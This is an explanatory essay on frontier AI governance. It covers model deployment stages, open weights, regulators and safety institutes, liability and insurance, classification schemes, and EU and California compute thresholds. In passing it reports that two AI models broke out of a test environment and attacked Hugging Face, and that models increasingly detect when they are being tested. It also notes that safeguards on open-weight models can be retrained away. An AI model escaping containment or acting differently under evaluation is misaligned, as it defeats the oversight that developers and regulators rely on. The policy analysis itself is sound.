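# What institutions governing frontier AI do: standards, testing, licensing and authority over deployment

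## Frontier AI and the bodies that govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write, program, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did one kind of task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

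Many of the proposals behind the present debate date from 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from universities, think tanks and AI companies, defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes "could" because many of the paper's proposals apply before anyone knows whether a model has such an ability. The paper also explains why existing regulators might miss the problem. Most AI rules apply to a particular setting, such as policing or power grids, but a frontier model goes into thousands of products, and its most dangerous users may not belong to any regulated sector.

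### The life of a model

To build a model, a developer first collects and filters text, code and images. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns from this data. In post-training, the developer uses further examples and feedback to make the model useful and teach it to refuse some requests. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

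An authority has the most options before a model is trained. It can restrict access to chips, require a risk assessment, or set rules for the data. Some of these options are no longer available once training ends. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent later malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences that developers add afterwards, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

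Employees normally use a new model before anyone else does. "Deployment" means making a model available for use, either within the developer's own company (internal deployment) or to outsiders (release). Developers increasingly deploy their best models internally to automate AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of this use as limited, although new rules in California, New York and the European Union call for periodic private reports. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

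At this stage the weights are still on the developer's machines, so an authority could change nearly everything, including which tasks the model performs, who monitors it and how well the company guards the file. But it cannot assume that an unreleased model is harmless. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

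Outside testing may start while a model is still in training. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. How much testers can find depends on their access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. An authority could set rules for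 who tests, what access they get, and what happens to the release if the results are bad.

Many developers then give a model to a few trusted partner organisations before, or instead of, releasing it to the general public. Anthropic offered its Mythos model, which has strong cyber capabilities, to a handful of partners under the name Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a similar group called Daybreak. At this stage an authority can still change the list of users or have the developer cut one off. The US government has apparently changed such lists. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the White House had begun to dictate which companies received new models, in an article that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). CNBC cited two unnamed people, and a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

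Developers can release a model to the public in two main ways. A developer can keep the weights and let customers send requests to its servers through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). It can then log traffic, refuse requests and close accounts, and an authority can order it to do any of these. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for download, in which case an authority's last fully effective decision is whether to let publication go ahead.

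A model's capabilities also change after release as users discover better ways of prompting it and developers connect it to search engines and other tools, so a safety test done at release goes out of date. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat the risk assessment when significant new information appears. The developer of a hosted model can send a fix to every user at once, or withdraw the model by switching it off. Withdrawal does not always contain the model's capabilities, because others can use its outputs to train an imitation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University did this with an OpenAI model, training Alpaca for less than $600. They later took Alpaca offline, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

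### Why no one can recall released weights

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can make copies that work as well as the original, pass them on, and run them without contacting the developer. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, against the terms of access. Hosting platforms can delete such files, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a motivated person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Nobody can make the holder of an old copy install a corrected version. Holders can also weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

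Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Many standard precautions fail once the weights are public, because they assume that the developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set stricter capability limits before publication. Their view carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open models.

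How dangerous open weights are depends on the model. The largest models need substantial computing power and expertise, which Tse and colleagues think concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines. For models too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risk. But open models have moved closer to the best closed ones. In OpenAI's own August 2025 test of practical biological knowledge, cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the company's open model scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed one. One test by one developer proves little about other abilities, but it does explain why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers release a model openly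 if it is safe enough and otherwise defer release.

Stealing a model's weights would have similar effects to releasing them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft, but they doubted that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Institutions and their functions

A legislature, such as the US Congress or a state assembly, writes the statutes that create duties and decides who enforces them. A regulator applies a statute to particular companies by collecting reports, investigating and imposing penalties. Courts settle disputes about statutes and how regulators apply them, and can order a company to act or to stop. A standards organisation, such as the Chinese national committee TC260, publishes technical specifications, which a company must follow only if a law or contract requires it.

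AI safety institutes are state-backed technical bodies that test advanced models and advise on standards, but they usually have no power to block anything. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Private auditors and evaluators, such as METR, also examine models or companies, often by agreement with the developer. International organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD collect evidence and help states coordinate, but they can rarely compel a company to do anything. Developers also govern AI through their own policies. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and release decisions.

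Governance functions, such as setting standards, testing and licensing, are distinct from the institutions that perform them. The British institute, for example, tests models and also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. Two American proposals from late 2026, neither of them law, show that drafters can assign the same work in very different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares one of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, with two other bills. The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government standards and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The other proposal, Anthropic's own draft bill, would divide the job of stopping a model among three parties, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Private evaluators would examine models and report imminent dangers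 within 72 hours, the Department of Commerce would ask for a halt, and a federal judge would decide. A developer could therefore argue its case before a judge, whereas the SAFE AI Act would leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary alone.

### Binding and voluntary rules

Breaking a binding rule can bring a penalty or a court order, while compliance with a voluntary rule depends on a company's interests, its reputation and its fear of stricter rules. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management for advanced models was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

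The main American example is the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with internal and external safety audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. Such promises can affect what companies do. OpenAI said that its agreements with the four assessors supported its commitments under the accord.

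In practice, binding and voluntary measures are not always easy to tell apart. A government with other favours to grant can make a request hard to refuse, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's unpublished framework for new models a "de facto" licensing system. A company's published promises can also be used as evidence against it. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the company's safety assurances were deceptive, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

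### Control before the activity and liability after harm

Some rules apply before an activity begins. The strictest is licensing, which requires a developer to get permission that the authority can refuse or revoke. Another is a duty to test before release. Other rules apply after something has gone wrong, through lawsuits, fines and compensation. These include liability, the legal duty to answer for harm one has caused, though liability also influences in advance the behaviour of anyone who expects to pay.

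Advocates of prior control doubt that this expectation is strong enough when the harm could be enormous. A company can lose no more than it owns, which legal economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims of a large enough catastrophe would also recover little of their losses.

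Fixes within liability law have been hard to design. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that resemble uninsurable ones, so that a developer would pay for the larger risk while it still could. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that the signal would be too noisy to make developers more careful. It proposes government as the insurer of last resort, but concedes that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. When a model's weights are open, it is also unclear who should be liable for harm after a stranger has modified the model. Anderljung and colleagues see timing as the deeper problem, because dangerous abilities can go unnoticed until after release, when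 the model may already have spread.

One argument for relying on liability and existing law is that they are already in force. California needed no AI statute to sue OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face. It relied on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a community. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The penalties could be small or large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counts one for each of the 80 or so losses of control that the state says OpenAI reported, they come to about $200,000 per defendant. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major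 AI laboratory has identified. The case shows that existing law can be used to sue a frontier developer, but no court has ruled, so it is not yet clear whether such a suit can change how a developer works.

Prior control is also difficult for officials to exercise. They must judge a model before its effects are visible, using tests that Bengio and colleagues describe as increasingly unreliable because models more often detect that they are being tested. If officials act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work. Anderljung and colleagues favour government intervention but acknowledge the danger of overregulation. Their evidence that users keep finding unexpected abilities after release also counts against any scheme that relies on a single decision beforehand. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows the model best, and makes careless choices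 expensive.

Defenders of liability propose compulsory insurance as an answer to the judgment-proof problem. Insurers charge more for greater risk, so a developer pays part of the cost of a possible disaster in premiums, years before it happens. The insurance has to be compulsory because companies that expect to escape the full cost of a disaster will not buy it voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, along with evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as the precedent for AI. Compulsory insurance works only to the extent that insurers can price the risk and pay the claims, which is a serious limit for a technology with no history of catastrophic claims.

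Legislators can combine the two approaches. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would be tested before deployment, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and until then harm to third parties would remain largely a matter for state law and the courts.

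## How governance functions are classified and compared

Scholars classify governance functions separately from institutions so that they can compare bodies with different names and legal forms, and identify functions that no body performs. They have not agreed on one scheme. The choice matters because a power that is listed separately in one scheme can be easy to miss within a broader category in another.

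### General schemes of regulation

In *The government of risk*, Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2001) asked why governments regulate different risks so differently. Their unit of analysis is the risk regulation regime: all the rules, bodies and practices that deal with one risk. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) explains, they wanted to study regulation in practice as well as on paper, so they looked for three components of control: setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour.

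A thermostat controls temperature with a chosen setting, a thermometer and a switch for the boiler. Governance of frontier AI can have the same three parts. A government might set a limit on how much help a model may give with biological weapons, test models against that limit, and make the developer fix or withdraw a model that fails. The tests give the government information but no control if it cannot make developers act on the results.

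The scheme makes such gaps easy to see. Hood and colleagues also argue that different parts of one regime may need different explanations. For instance, developers might gladly help write standards but resist inspections. But changing behaviour is a broad category that covers advice, fines, licence refusals and orders to switch a model off, so anyone who wants to know who can stop a release has to divide it further. The scheme also leaves out work that does not aim to control a risk, such as giving poorer countries access to AI.

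The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal instead divide the regulatory process into successive stages: agenda-setting, negotiation of the rule, implementation by companies, monitoring and enforcement. Agenda-setting, which means persuading others that a problem needs a rule, is the main addition to the three components. It matters for frontier AI because developers are very active in it. When Anthropic published a draft bill in 2026, for example, it was trying to set the agenda for a law that others would monitor and enforce.

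The order of the stages fits AI less well. Britain's institute began testing frontier models before any British statute had set a standard for them, so a kind of monitoring came before negotiation. A licensing authority also does much of its checking before the activity starts, whereas in the staged order, monitoring comes after implementation.

### Schemes made for AI

*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) was an early attempt to classify AI institutions by purpose. It covers bodies that governments might still create, such as a European AI agency, and describes four roles for them: coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator. Stix drew on earlier scholarship and examples of similar bodies, and also considered an institution's geography (its members and jurisdiction) and capacity (its staff and infrastructure). Her scheme leaves out non-governmental organisations and existing institutions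 that take on new work. She focused on new institutions because she thought they are difficult to change once they exist, so an early choice of purpose can constrain governments for years.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts eight functions that might be needed at the international level into two groups. The science and technology group covers safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The rulemaking and enforcement group covers setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power and data. The paper's authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

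Ho and colleagues derived this list by starting from reasons for states to act together and asking what work each reason would require. Their table lists the eight functions against four objectives, with "yes", "no" or "maybe" in each cell. Monitoring compliance, for example, is a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use but a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. They reason that states competing over AI have a motive to regulate it too little, so an agreement between them may need someone to check that they keep it.

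They then grouped the functions into four institutional models, looking for functions that work well together and for precedents in other fields:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states to apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
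- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it, as Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together on a large scale, as CERN does in particle physics.

Ho and colleagues also compared the functions with the work of existing bodies in 2023 and found little implementation support, oversight or certification. The OECD and others were already building consensus, standards organisations had begun work on norms, and American, Japanese and Dutch export controls restricted the sale of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

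Ho and colleagues define monitoring compliance as conducting audits and evaluations and issuing certifications and licences. This is a drawback for studying authority over deployment, because it puts an auditor who writes a report in the same category as an authority that can stop a developer by refusing permission. None of the eight functions is specifically about withdrawing a model after release or responding to an emergency. Ho and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and leave open whether new or existing organisations should perform these functions.

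Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, worked in the opposite direction. They collected what other people had suggested, 49 proposals for new AI institutions in all, and sorted them into seven models. They added 35 commonly cited examples of such institutions and 24 less familiar ones. The unit they classify is the proposed institution, and "function" in their usage means the purpose of a model:

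- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

The categories come from the literature, so they reflect what writers had in mind in 2023. Many proposals concerned enforcement, and much of the literature mentioned some kind of "IAEA for AI", but few proposals concerned emergencies. This difference reflects scholars' attention and doesn't show that enforcement matters more. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the useful functions would have been early warning and a coordinated response, which both belong to the neglected emergency category.

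The models also overlap. Maas and Villalobos discuss the Advanced AI Governance Organization twice, under coordination for its standards and under enforcement for its monitoring. The IAEA appears under four models: as a regulator, an inspector, the home of a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the keeper of a nuclear fuel bank. This is reasonable for a body that does several jobs, but it means that readers cannot infer what an institution does from its placement in one of the seven models.

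Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to international governance: national rules with effects abroad, existing international law applied to AI, existing institutions adapted to it, new institutions modeled on earlier ones, and entirely new kinds of institution. They state that their review mainly covers the fourth. It therefore leaves out treaties that create no institution and most of what governs frontier AI in 2026, including national statutes and safety institutes.

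The two schemes classify licensing differently. Ho and colleagues group licences with audits, as a way of monitoring compliance. Maas and Villalobos treat licensing regimes as a way of preventing dangerous activity, alongside bans, moratoria and export controls. Their grouping is better for studying power over developers because it separates the power to forbid an activity from the ability to observe it, though not cleanly, since their enforcement category also includes monitoring and verification.

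A separate literature lists what AI safety institutes do. The best-known list is in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who compared the British, American and Japanese institutes. They found that the institutes shared three functions (research, standards and cooperation), that safety evaluations were central to their work, and that none had regulatory powers. The list describes this type of institution by what its members have in common, so it is little help in telling them apart. Cooperation is also more a way of carrying out the other two functions than a separate one. For example, two institutes that test a model together are both cooperating and doing research.

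The institutes have since described their common work more narrowly. Their international network, once named after AI safety institutes, is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes.

### An index of 24 countries

A classification shows which functions an institution performs but not how well it performs them. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has tried to measure this for whole countries with an index of "governance readiness" for frontier AI. The index covers 24 countries, of which 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. Researchers from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors include developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent.

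The index has six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 factual yes-or-no questions, which the researchers answered from public documents. A fixed rule turns the answers for each indicator into a tier from S, the highest, to D. The researchers did not add up the tiers, so the index gives no overall score or ranking. The index counts only laws and institutions that existed by 31 August 2026, and only records of enforcement and other actions from January 2024 or later.

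The indicator for deployment control, number 2.4, comes closest to measuring who can stop a model. It rests on six questions:

- Do high-risk or frontier systems need approval, a licence or a filing before deployment?
- Does the law or another official rule require developers to reduce risks?
- Do domestic developers publish their access controls?
- Do arrangements exist for suspension, withdrawal, rollback or human takeover?
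- Has an authority actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024?
- Do domestic developers publish records of tests or safeguards from before deployment?

To reach tier S on deployment control, a country needs a "yes" on the first five questions. Tier A always requires both the arrangements for suspension and a case in which an authority acted. Only five of the 24 countries reached S or A on this indicator, compared with 16 for setting and updating standards and 16 for monitoring risk signals. Deployment control belongs to the technical safety and evaluation dimension, where 34 per cent of assessments were in the top two tiers, compared with 51 per cent for institutions and organisation.

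These results suggest that countries have found it easier to write standards and watch for risks than to control deployment. The pattern is plausible, and the method has strengths. The researchers recorded a document, a date and a web address for each judgement so that others could check it, and they did not treat adopting a rule as proof that it had been implemented.

The scores still depend on the researchers' choices about what to count. On the question about approval, a licence, which an authority can refuse, counts the same as a filing, which may only be a notification. "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence, so a secretive government can look inactive. Action by a privacy, consumer or competition authority against an AI product counts as regulatory action even if no frontier model is involved. European Union regulations count separately for France, Germany and Italy,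 so one law can raise three of the 24 results.

The tier rules can also produce odd comparisons. A country with a licensing law and a power to withdraw models would get a C for deployment control if it had not yet used either and none of its developers published safety records. A country with neither power would get a B if it required developers to reduce risks and one of them published its test results. These grades would mislead someone who wants to know which government could immediately stop a dangerous model, because only the first has the power to withdraw one.

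The World Internet Conference says that researchers reviewed the evidence, but its account of the method does not report how often two people independently reached the same answer, or include a test of how different tier rules would change the results. The index is reliable for the broad finding that few countries have used powers over deployment, but less so for small differences between tiers.

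### A rating of six regimes

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates sets of rules and institutions instead of countries. His criteria come from political theory and concern the quality of authority more than the functions it performs:

- Legitimacy: can the people bound by a decision understand and reasonably accept the reasons for it?
- Accountability: can an independent body see what is happening, demand an explanation and impose consequences?
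- Corrigibility: can someone outside correct or halt the AI system?
- Non-domination: can the people affected challenge decisions?
- Subsidiarity: do decisions take place at the lowest level that can handle them?
- Resilience: does the arrangement keep working under stress?

Rost answered the same six questions about six cases and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The cases are algorithms for criminal sentencing in American states, American regulation of AI medical devices, the EU AI Act, the IAEA's nuclear inspections, Britain's AI Security Institute, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. The IAEA does not regulate AI, so it serves as an analogy.

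Medical device regulation came out best, with only one rating below adequate. The Food and Drug Administration can recall products and withdraw authorisation, and Rost rates it strong on accountability and corrigibility. Sentencing algorithms and the EU AI Act each have three weak ratings (strained or failing), the British institute has four, and the voluntary commitments have six. Rost ordered the cases by how far the AI's capabilities exceed its overseers', and he thinks the results give some support to the idea that governance gets harder as this gap grows. He found legitimacy and non-domination weak in most cases, but corrigibility seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed, since a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how the system works.

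He notes that the most capable AI in his sample also has the youngest and weakest institutions, so he cannot tell from six cases which factor causes the problems. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are three, one, three and four, with no clear trend.

The ratings are also the judgements of one person, Rost, who designed the framework. He describes two of his ratings of the EU AI Act, on subsidiarity and resilience, as borderline between adequate and strained. If a second analyst chose "strained" for both, the Act would have five weak ratings and the British institute four. That would reverse their order, which was the only part of the shortened list that seemed to support his hypothesis.

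Corrigibility, the criterion closest to deployment authority, poses a harder problem. Rost rates the British institute as failing because it cannot require changes to a model or block a release. He rates the voluntary commitments only as strained, because developers can correct their own models and have sometimes delayed them. The institute tests models from largely the same developers, but their ability to correct those models raises only the rating of the commitments. Rost concedes that "failing" would be a defensible rating for the commitments too. The ratings differ because of where he drew the boundary of each case, so the difference does not mean that an unsafe model would be easier to stop without the institute.

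Larger projects have ways to deal with such disagreements. Rost points to V-Dem, a long-running study of democracy in which many experts rate countries and a statistical model estimates how much they disagree. He says adding independent raters is the most important next step for his own work. Until that happens, his written reasons are more useful than his totals, because readers can check whether a particular regulator has a particular power.

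### Three institutions under two schemes

The table applies the three control components of Hood and colleagues and the eight functions of Ho and colleagues to three institutions. Neither group classified these institutions, and Ho and colleagues had international organisations in mind, so people who accept the same facts can still disagree about some of the placements.

| Institution | Three control components | Eight functions | Where the codings disagree |
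|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Setting standards, gathering information, changing behaviour | Setting standards, supporting implementation, monitoring compliance | Power to have a model withdrawn counts as changing behaviour, but has no function of its own among the eight |
| UK AI Security Institute | Gathering information | Safety research, building consensus | Testing is the same work as the AI Office's under the three components, but counts as research among the eight |
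| US pre-release review | Gathering information and apparently changing behaviour; standards unpublished | Controlling inputs, monitoring compliance or distributing access | Deciding who receives a model has one place among the three components and three possible places among the eight |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its provider and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. All three control components are present, and the Office also fits the rulemaking half of the eight functions. But its most important power is hard to find among those functions, because an analyst who reads "monitoring compliance" in a table would not guess that it includes taking a model off the market.

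The schemes classify the British institute's testing differently. Hood and colleagues treat any test as a way of gathering information, regardless of who runs it or what happens afterwards. Ho and colleagues separate evaluation that advances scientific understanding from evaluation that checks compliance with a rule. Under their scheme, most of the institute's tests count as research because it has no binding standard to check against. Both classifications are correct, but the first groups the institute with a regulator's inspectors and the second with a university laboratory.

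The American review is the hardest to classify, because the White House disputes CNBC's account of it. If the government does decide which companies receive new models, the review changes developers' behaviour, and in that respect it resembles the AI Office more than the British institute. Among the eight functions, deciding who receives models could count as controlling inputs, because Ho and colleagues include models as inputs. It could also count as an informal licence or a decision about access. If classified as input control, the review would share no function with either European body.

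The three components are more useful for classifying institutions when the question is who can stop a model, provided the analyst also explains how each institution changes behaviour. The eight functions better capture work outside regulation, such as research and consensus-building, which make up most of what the British institute does.

### Formal mandates and actual power

All these schemes are easiest to apply to written mandates, because statutes and founding documents are public. But a mandate can overstate what an institution is able to do, since a legal power may exist well before there are staff to use it. Rost notes that the EU AI Act provides for the withdrawal of AI systems that break its rules, but that much of this depends on national authorities. By early 2025, only three of the 27 member states had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, and 14 had designated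 none. This matters less for general-purpose models, which the AI Office supervises centrally.

The IAEA has experienced inspectors but cannot make a state comply. Its board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. Serious consequences depend on the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. Classifying the IAEA by its inspection powers alone would describe its monitoring accurately but overstate its power to enforce.

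A body's formal mandate can also understate its power. Someone classifying the American review from published documents would record almost no powers, even if developers find its requests hard to refuse. Even a body that only coordinates others has some influence because, as Stix observes, it can make some governance efforts more prominent than others.

Some mandates also change quickly. A British minister set up the AI Security Institute without legislation. According to Rost, its remit shifted twice in its first 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security. A classification of its remit made in November 2023 would have been out of date by February 2025.

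Maas and Villalobos describe the same difficulty in international law, where a state can follow the letter of a treaty but evade its purpose. They add that rules can matter even when states bend them, because states still bargain with the rules in mind. They therefore call for research on whether institutions reduce risks in practice and not only in law, and acknowledge that their own review does not always assess this.

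One practical way to compare institutions' actual power is to look at what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate. The British institute cannot compel a developer to let it test a model before release, and nobody has to inform Parliament or the public of a refusal. A provider that refuses the European Commission risks a fine. In the United States, outsiders cannot tell what would likely follow a refusal, and that uncertainty may itself persuade a company to agree.

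Past use of a power is better evidence than a mandate, so the World Internet Conference was right to require a real case of suspension or restriction for its top tiers. But records of past use can miss informal influence. Developers may delay or change a model because they expect an authority to object, so the authority never has to issue an order. An official may also settle the matter by telephone, leaving no public record. To detect this kind of power, a researcher would need to know what the developer had planned to release, and when, before the government became involved.

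## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Before an official can apply a standard, demand a test or order a withdrawal under an AI law, someone has to decide that the law covers the model or developer. This decision, often called designation, is a governance function in its own right, although neither Hood and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues list it separately. Only general laws don't require this decision. For example, California could sue OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law without showing that any model had passed a threshold.

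A threshold that is too high misses dangerous models, while one that is too low imposes compliance costs on harmless developers and gives officials more models than they can examine properly.

### What a threshold can measure

Coverage thresholds are based on training compute, company size or capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Size usually means annual revenue. Capability means what the model can do, which someone has to find out by testing it.

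Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models are covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives several reasons for this choice. Developers plan their compute before training, so they know early whether a rule will apply. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold mostly affects rich companies. Finally, compute is related to capability. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text.

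For many language models a rule of thumb gives the figure:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters (the trained numbers that make up the model) and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 is there because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects the model. The rule applies to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

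Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

This is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but only about a quarter of California's, which is 10^26.

A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. One of their examples uses chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about eight weeks to train the model above.

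### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act divides general-purpose models into two classes. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The stricter class is for models with "systemic risk", whose providers must also assess and reduce that risk. A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has this figure.

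The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to start the procedure by notifying the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main training run, so a provider may notify the Commission before the model exists. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute, because any further training of the model adds to the total.

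When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, which can include actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The stricter duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument. They end if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

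The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, so it can cover a capable model below the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria from an annex to the Act, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and compute. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate its model, and the provider may be fined. The Commission must publish a list of all models with systemic risk, including those that qualify through the compute threshold, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

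A company that modifies someone else's model may also become a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that would be more than 8 × 10^24 operations, far more than most customers would use to adapt a model.

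The advantage of the European procedure is that the compute figure determines only a model's initial classification, and officials can then correct it if it wrongly includes or excludes the model. But officials depend heavily on providers' own compute estimates, for which the guidelines allow a 30 per cent margin of error. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

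### Compute and revenue in California

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) uses training compute and company size to define which developers it covers. As Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

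Whether California's AI disclosure law covers a developer depends on compute, and the developer's duties then depend on its revenue. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a report on its model, regardless of revenue. Large developers have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

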